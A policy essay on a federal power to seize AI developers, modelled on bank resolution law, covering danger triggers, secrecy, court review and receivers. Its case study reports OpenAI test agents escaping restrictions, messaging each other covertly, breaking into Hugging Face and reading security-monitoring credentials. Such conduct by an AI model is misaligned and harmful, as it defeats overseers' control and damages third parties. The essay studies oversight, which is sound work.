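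Their argument also explains why banking law is a sensible place to look for a template. A drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later, but a bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail. They think AI developers resemble banks in this respect, because an adversary might steal a research secret that isn't part of any model, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep models under control.

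The spending test avoids a weakness of the 85 percent rule, under which a group can change its status by selling a software division. A technology group with $300 billion of revenue that spends $15 billion on AI would be covered even though AI is a small part of its business. Congress would then have to decide what the government may seize. Counting spending across the whole group makes sense because it stops a company from splitting its research among subsidiaries, but officials should be allowed to seize only the parts that develop and store the models. Otherwise a failure in an AI laboratory could put a search engine or a warehouse network under federal management.

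Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their test would miss smaller firms if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They do not propose a takeover power, and they leave open what duties covered companies would have, from simple disclosure to supervision like that of nuclear plants. A billion-dollar threshold that works well for disclosure would be far too broad as the main test for seizure, so it can only determine which companies are eligible, as the term "financial company" does in Title II.

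The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, uses the 10^26 threshold and covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a system above it. A start-up that adapts a large, freely available model would be covered. That scope may be tolerable for a testing program, but a seizure law needs to cover a narrower group.

### What counts as danger

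Insolvency has meanings that accountants and judges have argued over for centuries, but people still disagree about which properties make an AI model dangerous and how to measure them.

Developers' own thresholds are one starting point for defining a trigger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of ability in hacking, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement at which the company must apply stronger controls. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking skills. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a company that withholds a model for such a reason has conceded the main premise of state control, which is that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch.

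An admission of this kind is good evidence because it reduces the company's sales, but it would soon stop being good evidence if it could lead to the company's seizure. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by dangerous properties would give developers "quite perverse incentives" to avoid investigating or disclosing them. They were writing about ordinary regulation, and the threat of seizure would presumably strengthen those incentives. Crossing a threshold also shows only what a model can do. Its developer may have behaved as officials should want, by finding the dangerous ability, reporting it and locking the model away.

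The first finding should therefore combine a dangerous capability with a failure to contain it. As in Title II, any one of several tests could be enough:

- Someone has stolen the model's weights, or probably will soon, and the company has not closed the gap in its security.
- The model is resisting oversight or shutdown, and the company cannot reliably stop it.
- The company is about to release or use the model without the safeguards that the law or its own published policy demands.
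- The company is hiding the model, or evidence about it, from officials who have a legal right to inspect it.

The test for stolen weights has to be based on the risk of future theft. Seizing a company does not recover a copy that a foreign government already holds, so a past theft matters mainly as evidence that another may follow.

A seizure law should define "loss of control" narrowly. The U.S. Senate bill's definition includes any case in which a system behaves "contrary to its instruction or programming", which would cover a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200. The bill also includes a much better phrase, "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms". A broad definition does little harm in a program that collects data, but in a seizure law it would let officials make the first finding whenever they liked.

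Forecasts also need a time limit. The 90 days that the Treasury suggested in 2018 for "danger of default" would be a reasonable maximum, though perhaps a long one for models that change every few months.

The second finding carries a greater risk of abuse. *Financial Stability and Bank Agency Discretion* (Skinner 2025) argues that "financial stability" is so vague that regulators acting in its name can easily escape scrutiny by Congress. "National security" is at least as vague, and judges are usually more reluctant to question it. A statute could instead list the harms that count. SB 1047, for example, covered certain outcomes that caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

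The list of triggers should also exclude some reasons the government might want control. The Cairo Review names four developments that could push Washington to take control: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a major advance that officials learn about too late, the armed forces' dependence on a company's models, and a Chinese breakthrough. Only the first two bear on whether the company is dangerous. In early 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic because the company would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. If the only test were "national security," a Secretary could cite that refusal as grounds for seizure.

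### No lesser measure

The sixth finding, which concerns convertible debt, already follows the principle that a regulator should use a milder tool first. For an AI developer, the milder tools might be, in order of severity, an order to stop one training run, resident inspectors, a ban on releasing a model, and government custody of the weights alone. In June 2026, officials restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model without taking over the company.

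Many of these tools have no secure legal basis. The short answer in the memo *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* is that current law would not support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier AI. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the President direct some industrial production, came closest. Officials used it to demand safety-test results, but nobody has used its power to allocate materials and facilities since the Cold War.

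A Secretary with no power to order a pause could truthfully find that no lesser measure was available, so the weakness of ordinary regulation would make a seizure easier to justify. Congress would have to create lesser orders, such as a pause, in the same statute. The Secretary should then explain why each one failed or would take too long. The possibility that the company might not obey should not be enough unless it has refused an order or there is specific evidence that it will.

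### Who could hold the keys

Title II relies on agencies that had supervised banks for decades, but no agency has comparable experience with AI developers. The Cairo Review reports that cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised the decision on Fable 5.

| Candidate | Expertise | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | Tests frontier models under voluntary agreements | Weak; it answers to a cabinet secretary |
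| National Security Agency | Strong on hacking and on protecting secrets | Weak; it reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos itself |
| Energy Department | Long experience with nuclear secrets; the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give it an AI testing program | Weak; the President can dismiss its Secretary |
| Federal Reserve Board | None in AI safety | Strong, while governors keep their protection from dismissal |
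| Private testing groups | Strong | Independent of the President, but may depend on developers for access and work |
| Cloud providers | Can see much of how models run | Weak; they are the developers' suppliers and often their competitors |

No candidate has both qualities. A new expert commission would not solve this by itself, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* the President could probably dismiss its members at will. The Federal Reserve's exemption rests on its history in monetary policy, so Congress could hardly extend it to a board of computer scientists.

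Congress could still make dismissals less useful by fixing the number of votes required. Suppose an AI board has five seats and therefore needs four votes to approve a seizure. If the President dismisses two members who object, two of the remaining three can approve it under Title II's rule, which counts only members "then serving". If the statute instead required four votes regardless of vacancies, the board could not act after the dismissals until the Senate confirmed a replacement. This would protect the company without limiting the President's power to dismiss members, but an ordinary vacancy could also block action in a real emergency.

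Expertise takes longer to supply. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments must start building competent institutions before the danger is clear, because the work takes so long. They would start with reporting duties, whistleblower protection and testing before release. Without any of these, a board would have to rely on the word of the company or the agency seeking the seizure.

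### The Hugging Face attack as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that can take a series of actions on a computer by itself. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. The agents were supposed to work alone and, in many cases, without the internet. Some got stuck, found ways to leave each other messages and searched other companies' systems for the answers.

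Together, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and several news reports show who knew what on most of the important days.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission and used an improvised message board | A team inside OpenAI |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the board | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue |
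| July 5 | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, and later rebuilt the affected system | OpenAI's security leaders, who did not grasp the importance of the board |
| July 9–13 | Agents broke into an application on Modal, a cloud platform, and then into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by AI agents | The public, though not whose agents they were |
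| July 19–20 | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected its agents to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |

The entry for June 27 comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI does not seem to have recognized its own agents' work even when it read about the attack. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the company contacted Hugging Face on July 16 to ask whether it had been affected. Four days later, it learned that its own agents were responsible, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been canceled because the attackers had used them.

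OpenAI would have met the coverage test on any of these dates. The model that did most of the damage was for internal use only, so a law that applied only to publicly released models would not have covered it.

On June 27, officials could not have justified the other findings even if they had known everything. Agents had escaped some restrictions, but OpenAI could still end the test, and ordering it to do so was an obvious step short of seizure.

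The case for a danger finding was strongest on July 12, when the agents had gained control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers and the people responsible for the agents did not know. But there is no public sign that any official knew either. The sixth finding would also have been hard to make, because a telephone call might have been enough to get OpenAI to stop the tests. OpenAI began stopping them on July 19, once it understood that something was wrong.

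By July 21 a Secretary could have learned from the news who was responsible. OpenAI was stopping the tests and later reported that it had quarantined the model's weights and delayed its most advanced training runs. The Secretary's best argument for a seizure would have been that an earlier fix had failed. The company rebuilt the affected system after July 5, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board. That is a good reason to send inspectors and forbid further tests until they approve, but it falls well short of showing that only a takeover would work.

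The known damage also falls short of a catastrophe. Axios reports that the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Access to those credentials is the most worrying detail, because agents that could switch off the monitoring would come much closer to a real loss of control.

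Officials who acted in July would have had little information. On July 29, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, listed basic facts that OpenAI had still not supplied. On August 26, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, revealed that about 700 agents had taken part. Until then, the attack had seemed to involve one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research to do this review and had limited it to the events of July 7 to 13. Those dates excluded the warnings from May and June. A board deciding on a seizure would need investigators who could decide for themselves what period to review.

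Title II's 24-hour hearing would not have helped in this case, because the main intrusion ended eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role. The delay came from detection and reporting. A duty to report every case in which an agent reached the internet without permission would have produced a report in late May, about six weeks before the attack. That duty could not depend on staff judgment, because the staff who saw the June alert decided they could carry on.

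A Secretary could have made a serious case that the redesigned findings were met if OpenAI had refused an order to stop the tests, or if the agents had copied their own weights to computers outside the company's control and managers had concealed it. In the second case, taking over OpenAI still would not have removed the copies.

### Whether the government should have this power

The safety argument for public control is older than these events. An essay on Portside warned that runaway AI could suddenly disrupt power, food supplies and financial markets, and called for the United States to "nationalize key parts of AI." Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has mused that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at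 most mental work. Both statements concern who should build powerful AI, whereas a takeover power modeled on Title II would leave development in private hands until a particular company had failed to control what it built.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes government control in any form, including both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" versions such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50 percent public stake in large AI companies. He argues that markets discover which ideas work by letting many firms try, while officials would have to pick the firms and technologies that deserve support. He predicts that companies would then compete for political favor and that regulated monopoly would follow. He prefers broad-based taxes and generally applicable rules.

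Most of this criticism concerns lasting ownership, and it is less persuasive against a temporary receiver who may act only after a specific failure. Taxes and general rules also cannot stop a model that is already attacking computers, unless the rules include emergency orders. But Thierer's worry about political favor applies even if the power is never used. A developer that knew the President could have it seized might agree to government requests it would otherwise refuse, such as the Pentagon's in early 2026. Requiring narrow findings and letting a board block a seizure would reduce that pressure but not remove it.

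Partial control falls between these positions. The Cairo Review expects the US government to move in stages, first demanding information, then attaching conditions to training and release, then tying the companies closely to defense work. It treats a full takeover as a last resort for a crisis, partly because the companies have so many contracts and investors that seizing them would raise questions about compensation, patents and liability that nobody could settle quickly. This is a forecast, but it supports requiring lesser measures first, since officials who already had inspectors in a laboratory and the power to halt a training run would rarely need to seize the company.

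Partial control has its own weakness, according to the same article, because it can grow through a series of improvised crisis decisions without Congress ever voting on it. If a statute listed the required findings and named the decision-makers, companies would at least know what could make them lose their independence. Whether that is worth the risk of abuse depends heavily on whose approval a seizure would require. No agency is both expert and independent, which is a good reason to pass the reporting duties and lesser orders first.

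Proposals in Congress have gone no further than asking for options. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would make developers hand over code, training data and model weights to the Energy Department on request. They could not deploy an advanced system without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The bill gives nobody the power to carry out a nationalization, and it has no findings, receiver or court procedure. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn contains similar wording, which The Cairo Review describes as an early sign of contingency planning. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill was referred to committee on the day it was introduced in September 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed that referral as its latest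 action.

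## Secrecy, speed and court review when the target is an AI developer

### What secrecy would protect

Title II keeps a seizure secret so that lenders do not pull out their money before the FDIC takes control. A run would do little harm to a developer with plenty of cash. News of a seizure might drive away customers and staff, but that would not immediately make the developer's models more dangerous.

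Officials would worry instead that someone might copy, move or delete the model weights before they arrived. If a large model's weights fill 2 terabytes, copying them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 27 minutes. An employee could also walk out with them on a portable drive.

The developer employs most of the people who could do this, and Title II requires the Secretary to notify its directors. The directors would probably learn of the determination before the petition reached the court and might then have another 24 hours to act, while customers and the public heard nothing. That is backwards for an AI developer, because officials need to surprise the company and have much less reason to keep the seizure from the public once they control the weights.

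Deletion is less clearly a threat than copying. If a model is as dangerous as officials believe, deleting every copy would end the danger. But if the company also deleted its logs, investigators might never find out whether a thief had already copied the weights.

Some secrecy could still be useful after a seizure. If a hole in a developer's security becomes public, other thieves could try to exploit it until someone fixes it, which may take days or weeks. The government may also have learned of a theft from an intelligence source it wants to protect, though that would justify withholding only a few facts, not the whole case. Neither reason supports a criminal ban on disclosure with no end date.

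Officials may need to keep a shutdown plan secret from the model itself if it resists oversight. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had read stored credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring. Officials would have to keep the plan off every system that a model with that kind of access could read, and might have to brief the company's engineers in person.

### What a listed company owes its investors

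Alphabet and Meta, which both train frontier models, are publicly traded. A listed company has four business days to report certain events, including the appointment of a receiver. Title II's first hearing ends well before that deadline, so keeping the hearing secret seldom conflicts with the reporting rule. The duty not to mislead investors is harder to reconcile with secrecy because it has no grace period. The commercial lender's executives could avoid speaking to investors for one trading day, but an AI developer under a sealed order for a week might have an earnings call or a share sale during that time.

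A seizure statute could solve this problem by copying a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023. The rule requires listed companies to report a serious cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. If the Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, the company may wait 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend the delay for limited periods. The seizure statute would similarly require an official to justify each period of silence, and the company would not be liable for keeping quiet during it.

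Investors who bought shares during the secrecy period would still pay too much. The exchange could halt trading to protect them, but then everyone would know that something was wrong. This is a good reason to limit the period to days.

### The supply-chain-risk designation of March 2026

The government took emergency action against Anthropic twice in 2026 without a statute designed for the purpose. The first case grew out of Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense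 Production Act to force it to provide its services.

At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. On March 3 he made a formal determination under 41 U.S.C. 4713, a law on the security of federal purchasing. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he found that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action. The department then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days.

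He also designated the company under a second statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California and petitions the D.C. Circuit |
| March 26 | The California judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocks the government's orders |
| April 8 | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the section 4713 designation |
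| August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| September 25 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the section 4713 designation, 2 to 1 |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |
| November 18 | The government opposes a rehearing by the full court |

A four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the department's reasons for the section 3252 designation. He feared mainly that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector said in sworn statements that the company cannot access a model once the department has deployed it, and the government offered no evidence against them. Lin concluded that the memo rested on a "core misunderstanding" that Anthropic could easily have cleared up if anyone had asked. She also found that the department had unlawfully retaliated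 against the company for its public criticism, and that no urgency excused the lack of a hearing. The department had continued negotiating a contract with Anthropic while calling it a danger.

The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied instead on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had stopped the model from doing tasks that government users asked for. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the judges thought the department could reasonably fear that a defense system built on Claude might "fail to engage". They rejected the due process claim because the department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and its reasons and let it contest the decision. They rejected the free speech claim because they thought the dispute was over a contract term.

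The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because section 3252 requires a risk from an "adversary", while section 4713 covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions but held that section 4713 does not require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress was concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage, not with an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

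The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld and Lin's permanent injunction against the other orders both remain in force for now (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). In its latest filing, the government argues that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major panel rulings in the executive's favor since 2018.

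A designation only takes away customers, so neither decision shows how a court would treat the seizure of a whole company. But the case does show the risk of loosely worded triggers, because a single verb, "manipulate", was enough to bring a disagreement over contract terms within a national security statute.

Courts may also excuse a failure to follow a statute's safeguards. Section 4713 normally requires notice and a chance to respond before a designation. In its rehearing petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic objects that the majority treated procedural shortfalls as harmless because an earlier response would not have changed the Secretary's mind. That reasoning gives the procedure less force when an official is more determined to act. Congress could prevent this in a seizure statute by providing that an order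 lapses if officials skip a required step, even if the step would not have changed their decision.

### The Commerce Department's letter of June 12

The government took the second action faster and gave fewer reasons. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes a scramble of about 24 hours. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. On the afternoon of Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it now needed a license to provide either model to any "foreign person", including its own foreign employees.

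Anthropic decided it could comply only by withdrawing both models worldwide. It restored public access to Fable 5 on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern. Rasser notes that it is still unclear whether anyone outside Amazon had checked the claim.

The government relied on export control law. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* had earlier described "is informed" letters, which the Commerce Department can use to tell an individual company that a particular action needs a license. Lutnick's letter appears to have worked much the same way. But courts have not settled whether a foreigner receives an export by typing a question into a model on an American server, since the software never leaves the country.

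Legion LegalTech, a customer that had lost access, sued on June 23. It argued that no statute authorized the order and that Congress must clearly authorize executive action on a question this important. Rasser, writing a month later, mentioned no ruling. Fable 5 had returned a week after the filing, so the government could argue that no live dispute remained.

The episode weakens one argument for copying Title II, that officials cannot act quickly without it. They acted within about a day and did not need a judge's approval. But they lacked a clear legal basis, a tested factual claim and any option milder than a rule that took both models away from everyone.

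### Evidence the company may not see

In a national security case, the government may want to show a judge evidence while withholding it from the company. The leading case is *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near airspace that the Navy used. President Obama ordered it to sell them. The statute barred courts from reviewing his decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure. The government had to tell the company about the action, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, but could keep classified evidence secret. Henderson, who dissented in the Anthropic case, wrote the opinion.

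The Supreme Court has not decided how much of a case against a company can rest on material the company's lawyers never see. It avoided the question in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), when it upheld a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or see it banned in the United States. The government had filed classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not read, but the Court relied only on the public record. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately to welcome that choice and warn about secret evidence.

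*Ralls* would help an AI developer a lot, because the most important evidence is likely to be the developer's own logs and test results. The government can hardly claim that these are secret from the company that made them. Even in the Anthropic litigation, it filed its entire record on the public docket in California. The sensitive evidence would usually be narrower, such as how an intelligence agency knows who is behind a theft.

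Lawyers with security clearances could test that part. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012), a federal appeals court held that officials who relied on classified evidence should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a cleared lawyer read it. But clearances take time, and the Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before letting it support classified projects. Congress would need a list of lawyers who already had clearances, like the list of outside advisers that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court keeps for its secret cases.

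A lawyer with a security clearance could not discuss the secret evidence with the client. If the government misread a technical fact, the lawyer might miss an error that the client's engineers would have caught. A judge could reduce this problem by making the government release an unclassified version of every technical claim, even when the source stays secret.

### Whether a judge could assess the danger in a day

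Some of the danger findings proposed earlier would suit a fast hearing. A judge can decide quickly whether a company disobeyed an order or refused to admit inspectors, because the answer is in a few documents. It is harder to tell whether someone has copied the weights, but engineers can often trace a transfer through network logs.

Predictions about what a model can do would be harder for a court to review. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, finds no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI-driven improvement of AI, and no agreed evaluation methods even for hacking or biological, chemical and nuclear risks. A judge who had to value 3,000 property loans would at least know what a valuation involves, whereas experts on AI might disagree about which test to run. If the court deferred to the Secretary's reasoned choice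 of test, that choice would decide the case before the company could argue its side.

The Anthropic litigation suggests how a rushed judge might behave. Lin took 17 days to issue her first ruling. The D.C. Circuit, which would hear appeals in a Title II case, took 30 days to refuse to suspend the designation. The court described Anthropic's side of the balance as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Judges who weigh the interests that way after a month would be unlikely to stop a seizure when they have a day to decide. And if Michael's memo had been the only evidence before a judge at a sealed hearing, perhaps nobody would have found its mistake by the deadline.

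Rasser proposes that experts examine the claim before a court does. An independent agency would normally review each frontier model for 30 days before release. In an acute emergency, it would conduct a 72-hour review and could then impose a temporary order. Independent validation and a written determination would be due within 30 days. He thinks 72 hours is enough because the agency would only be checking one specific claim against tests it had already run.

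That is reasonable for a known model with a reported flaw, as in June. It would be less reliable for an unreleased model that the agency had never tested. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Rasser would build on, has about 30 staff.

Rasser's proposal also reverses Title II's most doubtful feature, which is that the government gets the company if the judge does not rule in time. Under his proposal, the officials' order lapses if they miss a deadline. A real danger could then return because an overworked agency ran out of time. But the government can reduce that risk by hiring more people, whereas a company has no way to speed up a judge.

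### One suspected theft under three designs

At 6:00 on a Friday evening, officials learn that 1.4 terabytes have left a developer's network over the past three nights. Classified intelligence links the destination to a foreign government. The developer's best model fills 2 terabytes. If a thief is copying it at the same nightly rate, the copy will reach almost 1.9 terabytes during the coming night and be complete early on Sunday. But the traffic might instead be a backup to a data center the developer rents.

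Under Title II's sealed hearing procedure, the Secretary notifies the directors and files the petition at once, so the judge has until 6:00 on Saturday evening to rule. An outside thief working at the usual pace would not yet have a complete copy by then, but an insider who heard about the petition would need only a few more minutes to get one. If the judge rejected the petition and the Secretary refiled at 9:00 that evening, as in the lender's case, the new deadline would be Sunday night, after the outside thief had finished.

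An innocent developer would also fare badly. The data center's owner could confirm the backup, but the developer might commit a crime by telling the owner why the question was urgent. The judge would then decide only whether the Secretary's suspicion was reasonable, which it was on these facts.

Under the House model, officials appoint the receiver at 6:00 on Friday and cut the connection, which is the fastest way to stop a theft. If the traffic was a backup, the owners can prove it in open court with all their records, but probably not soon. Anthropic's two cases took 171 and 200 days from filing to judgment, although the D.C. Circuit had expedited the second.

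An AI developer could also raise a Fourth Amendment objection to the House model that would be weak coming from a bank. In *Al Haramain*, the court held that the Treasury needed a warrant to freeze an American charity's assets. Banks accept close supervision when they enter the business, but an AI developer has no federal charter and no resident examiners. It could argue that officials need a judge's permission before they enter, unless there is no time to get it.

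A court could impose a short freeze and then hold a full hearing. For example, government lawyers go to a judge on a Friday evening without telling the developer. At 10:00 the judge orders everyone not to copy, move or delete the developer's model weights and logs. The order also bars the systems that hold them from sending out anything except ordinary answers to customers. Federal marshals and a neutral engineer deliver the order to the developer and its cloud provider at the same time, and check that all other outbound traffic is blocked. The developer's managers keep running the rest of the company.

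The judge holds a full hearing within seven days, and the government must prove its case there. The developer brings the data center's records, and a lawyer with a security clearance examines the intelligence about the traffic's destination. If the traffic was a backup, the freeze ends, and the company's work has been restricted for at most a week. If it was a theft, the judge can extend the freeze, order repairs or authorize a receiver.

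Congress has already written a similar rule for private disputes. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can ask a federal judge to seize stolen trade secrets without warning the person who has them. The company must show, among other things, that the person would evade an ordinary court order and would destroy, move or hide the material if warned. The judge must write findings, order the narrowest seizure that will work, and hold a hearing within seven days. The company bears the burden of proof at that hearing. It must also post security, and it can owe damages if the seizure was wrongful.

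Courts have also let the government act without warning in national security cases when assets might vanish. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited "asset flight" from a suspected terrorist group as a reason to act before a hearing. A file that an insider can copy in 27 minutes is at least as likely to be moved out of reach as money in a bank account.

| | Sealed 24-hour hearing | House model | Freeze, then full hearing |
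|---|---|---|---|
| Theft stopped | By Saturday at 6:00 p.m., if the first petition succeeds | Friday at 6:00 p.m. | Friday at about 10:00 p.m. |
| Does the company get a warning? | Yes | No | No |
| Hearing on all the evidence | Never | Probably after months | Within seven days |
| If the judge needs more time | The government wins | The receiver stays | The freeze lapses unless the judge extends it |
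| Ban on speaking | Criminal, with no end date | None needed | A short seal that the judge must justify |

The freeze best answers the due process objection. The government can act first in an emergency, as in *Fahey*, and a prompt hearing follows while the company is still intact. Under the *Mathews* test, the burden of the extra safeguard on the government is a delay of about four hours in stopping the theft and up to a week in putting a receiver in charge.

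The House model is slightly better on judicial power because the court takes no part until it can hear the whole case. The freeze is nearly as good if the judge may consider every finding and the government does not win by default when a deadline passes. Judges have long issued temporary orders without hearing the other side, and the federal rules normally limit such orders to 14 days with one extension.

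The House model also poses the least risk to free speech, because officials keep their own plan secret and don't need to gag anyone. A freeze needs secrecy only until the marshals arrive. The judge could extend the secrecy for a few days if, for example, the hole in the developer's security was still open. Courts have required that kind of specific reason for other gag orders. Neither design needs a permanent ban on disclosure. The bankruptcy uniformity objection mostly does not apply under any of the three, because a law for taking over a solvent developer does not divide an insolvent company's property among its creditors.

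Rasser's 72-hour review would be too slow by itself in this case, because it would end on Monday evening, more than a day after the thief had a complete copy. It would work better during a freeze, when the agency could test the government's claim and give the judge a written opinion before the hearing.

The four hours it takes to obtain the freeze could still matter. Congress could let officials impose one themselves for up to 24 hours if they cannot reach a judge in time. The order would end automatically unless a judge approved it. A freeze also requires people inside the company to carry it out. If managers obstruct the marshals, the government has much stronger grounds for the seizure it did not ask for on Friday.

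## What a receiver would do with a solvent AI developer

If the managers obstructed the marshals and a judge let officials take over the whole company, a law copied from Title II would require the receiver to liquidate the developer. That duty suits a failed lender, whose loans other firms can safely buy. Officials who seize an AI developer would usually have a narrower aim that doesn't require closing the company. They might need to contain one model, secure its weights against thieves, keep the service running while engineers repair a flaw, or stop a single training run.

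Liquidation could even make the danger worse. Title II requires the receiver to seek the highest present value for the assets, and a developer's most valuable asset may be the model that prompted the seizure. The receiver would then have to look for a buyer. Deleting the model might also be unlawful. The U.S. Code forbids the FDIC to destroy a seized company's business records unless a court order or another federal law requires it, and the definition of records includes computer files the company needs for its business. Model weights arguably fit that definition. Congress presumably wanted to preserve evidence about failed firms, so an AI statute should keep the rule for logs and make an exception for weights.

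The statute would also need a different rule for when a receivership ends. Title II limits it to a set number of years, but a security seizure should end when the danger that justified it has gone, and the receiver should then return the company to its owners.

### Which powers fit the assets

The receiver would immediately acquire legal title to every copy of the model weights, but not physical control of any of them. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, so copies probably sit on machines that several other companies own. Under Title II, the FDIC can issue subpoenas, which could help trace copies. It can also ask a court to place any person's assets under a trustee's control, without the usual proof that the harm is immediate and irreparable. A receiver could use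 that power against an employee who had taken a copy home, but not against a foreign government.

Unlike a bank's loans, an AI developer's models might react to a change of management. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models could "resist shutdown" and conceal information, according to Saini and Wang's *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*. The company also depends on those models, which wrote 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A receiver who isolated them all would lose most of the company's programming capacity, but one who left them running might have a suspect model maintaining the systems meant to contain it. Using an older model that nobody suspects would be a reasonable compromise.

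**Computing.** Title II's 90-day pause on ending contracts would be very useful, since it would prevent a cloud provider from cutting the developer off merely because of the seizure. The receiver would still have to pay the bills. Anthropic's contracts include about $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon, $44.9 billion with Microsoft and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation*.

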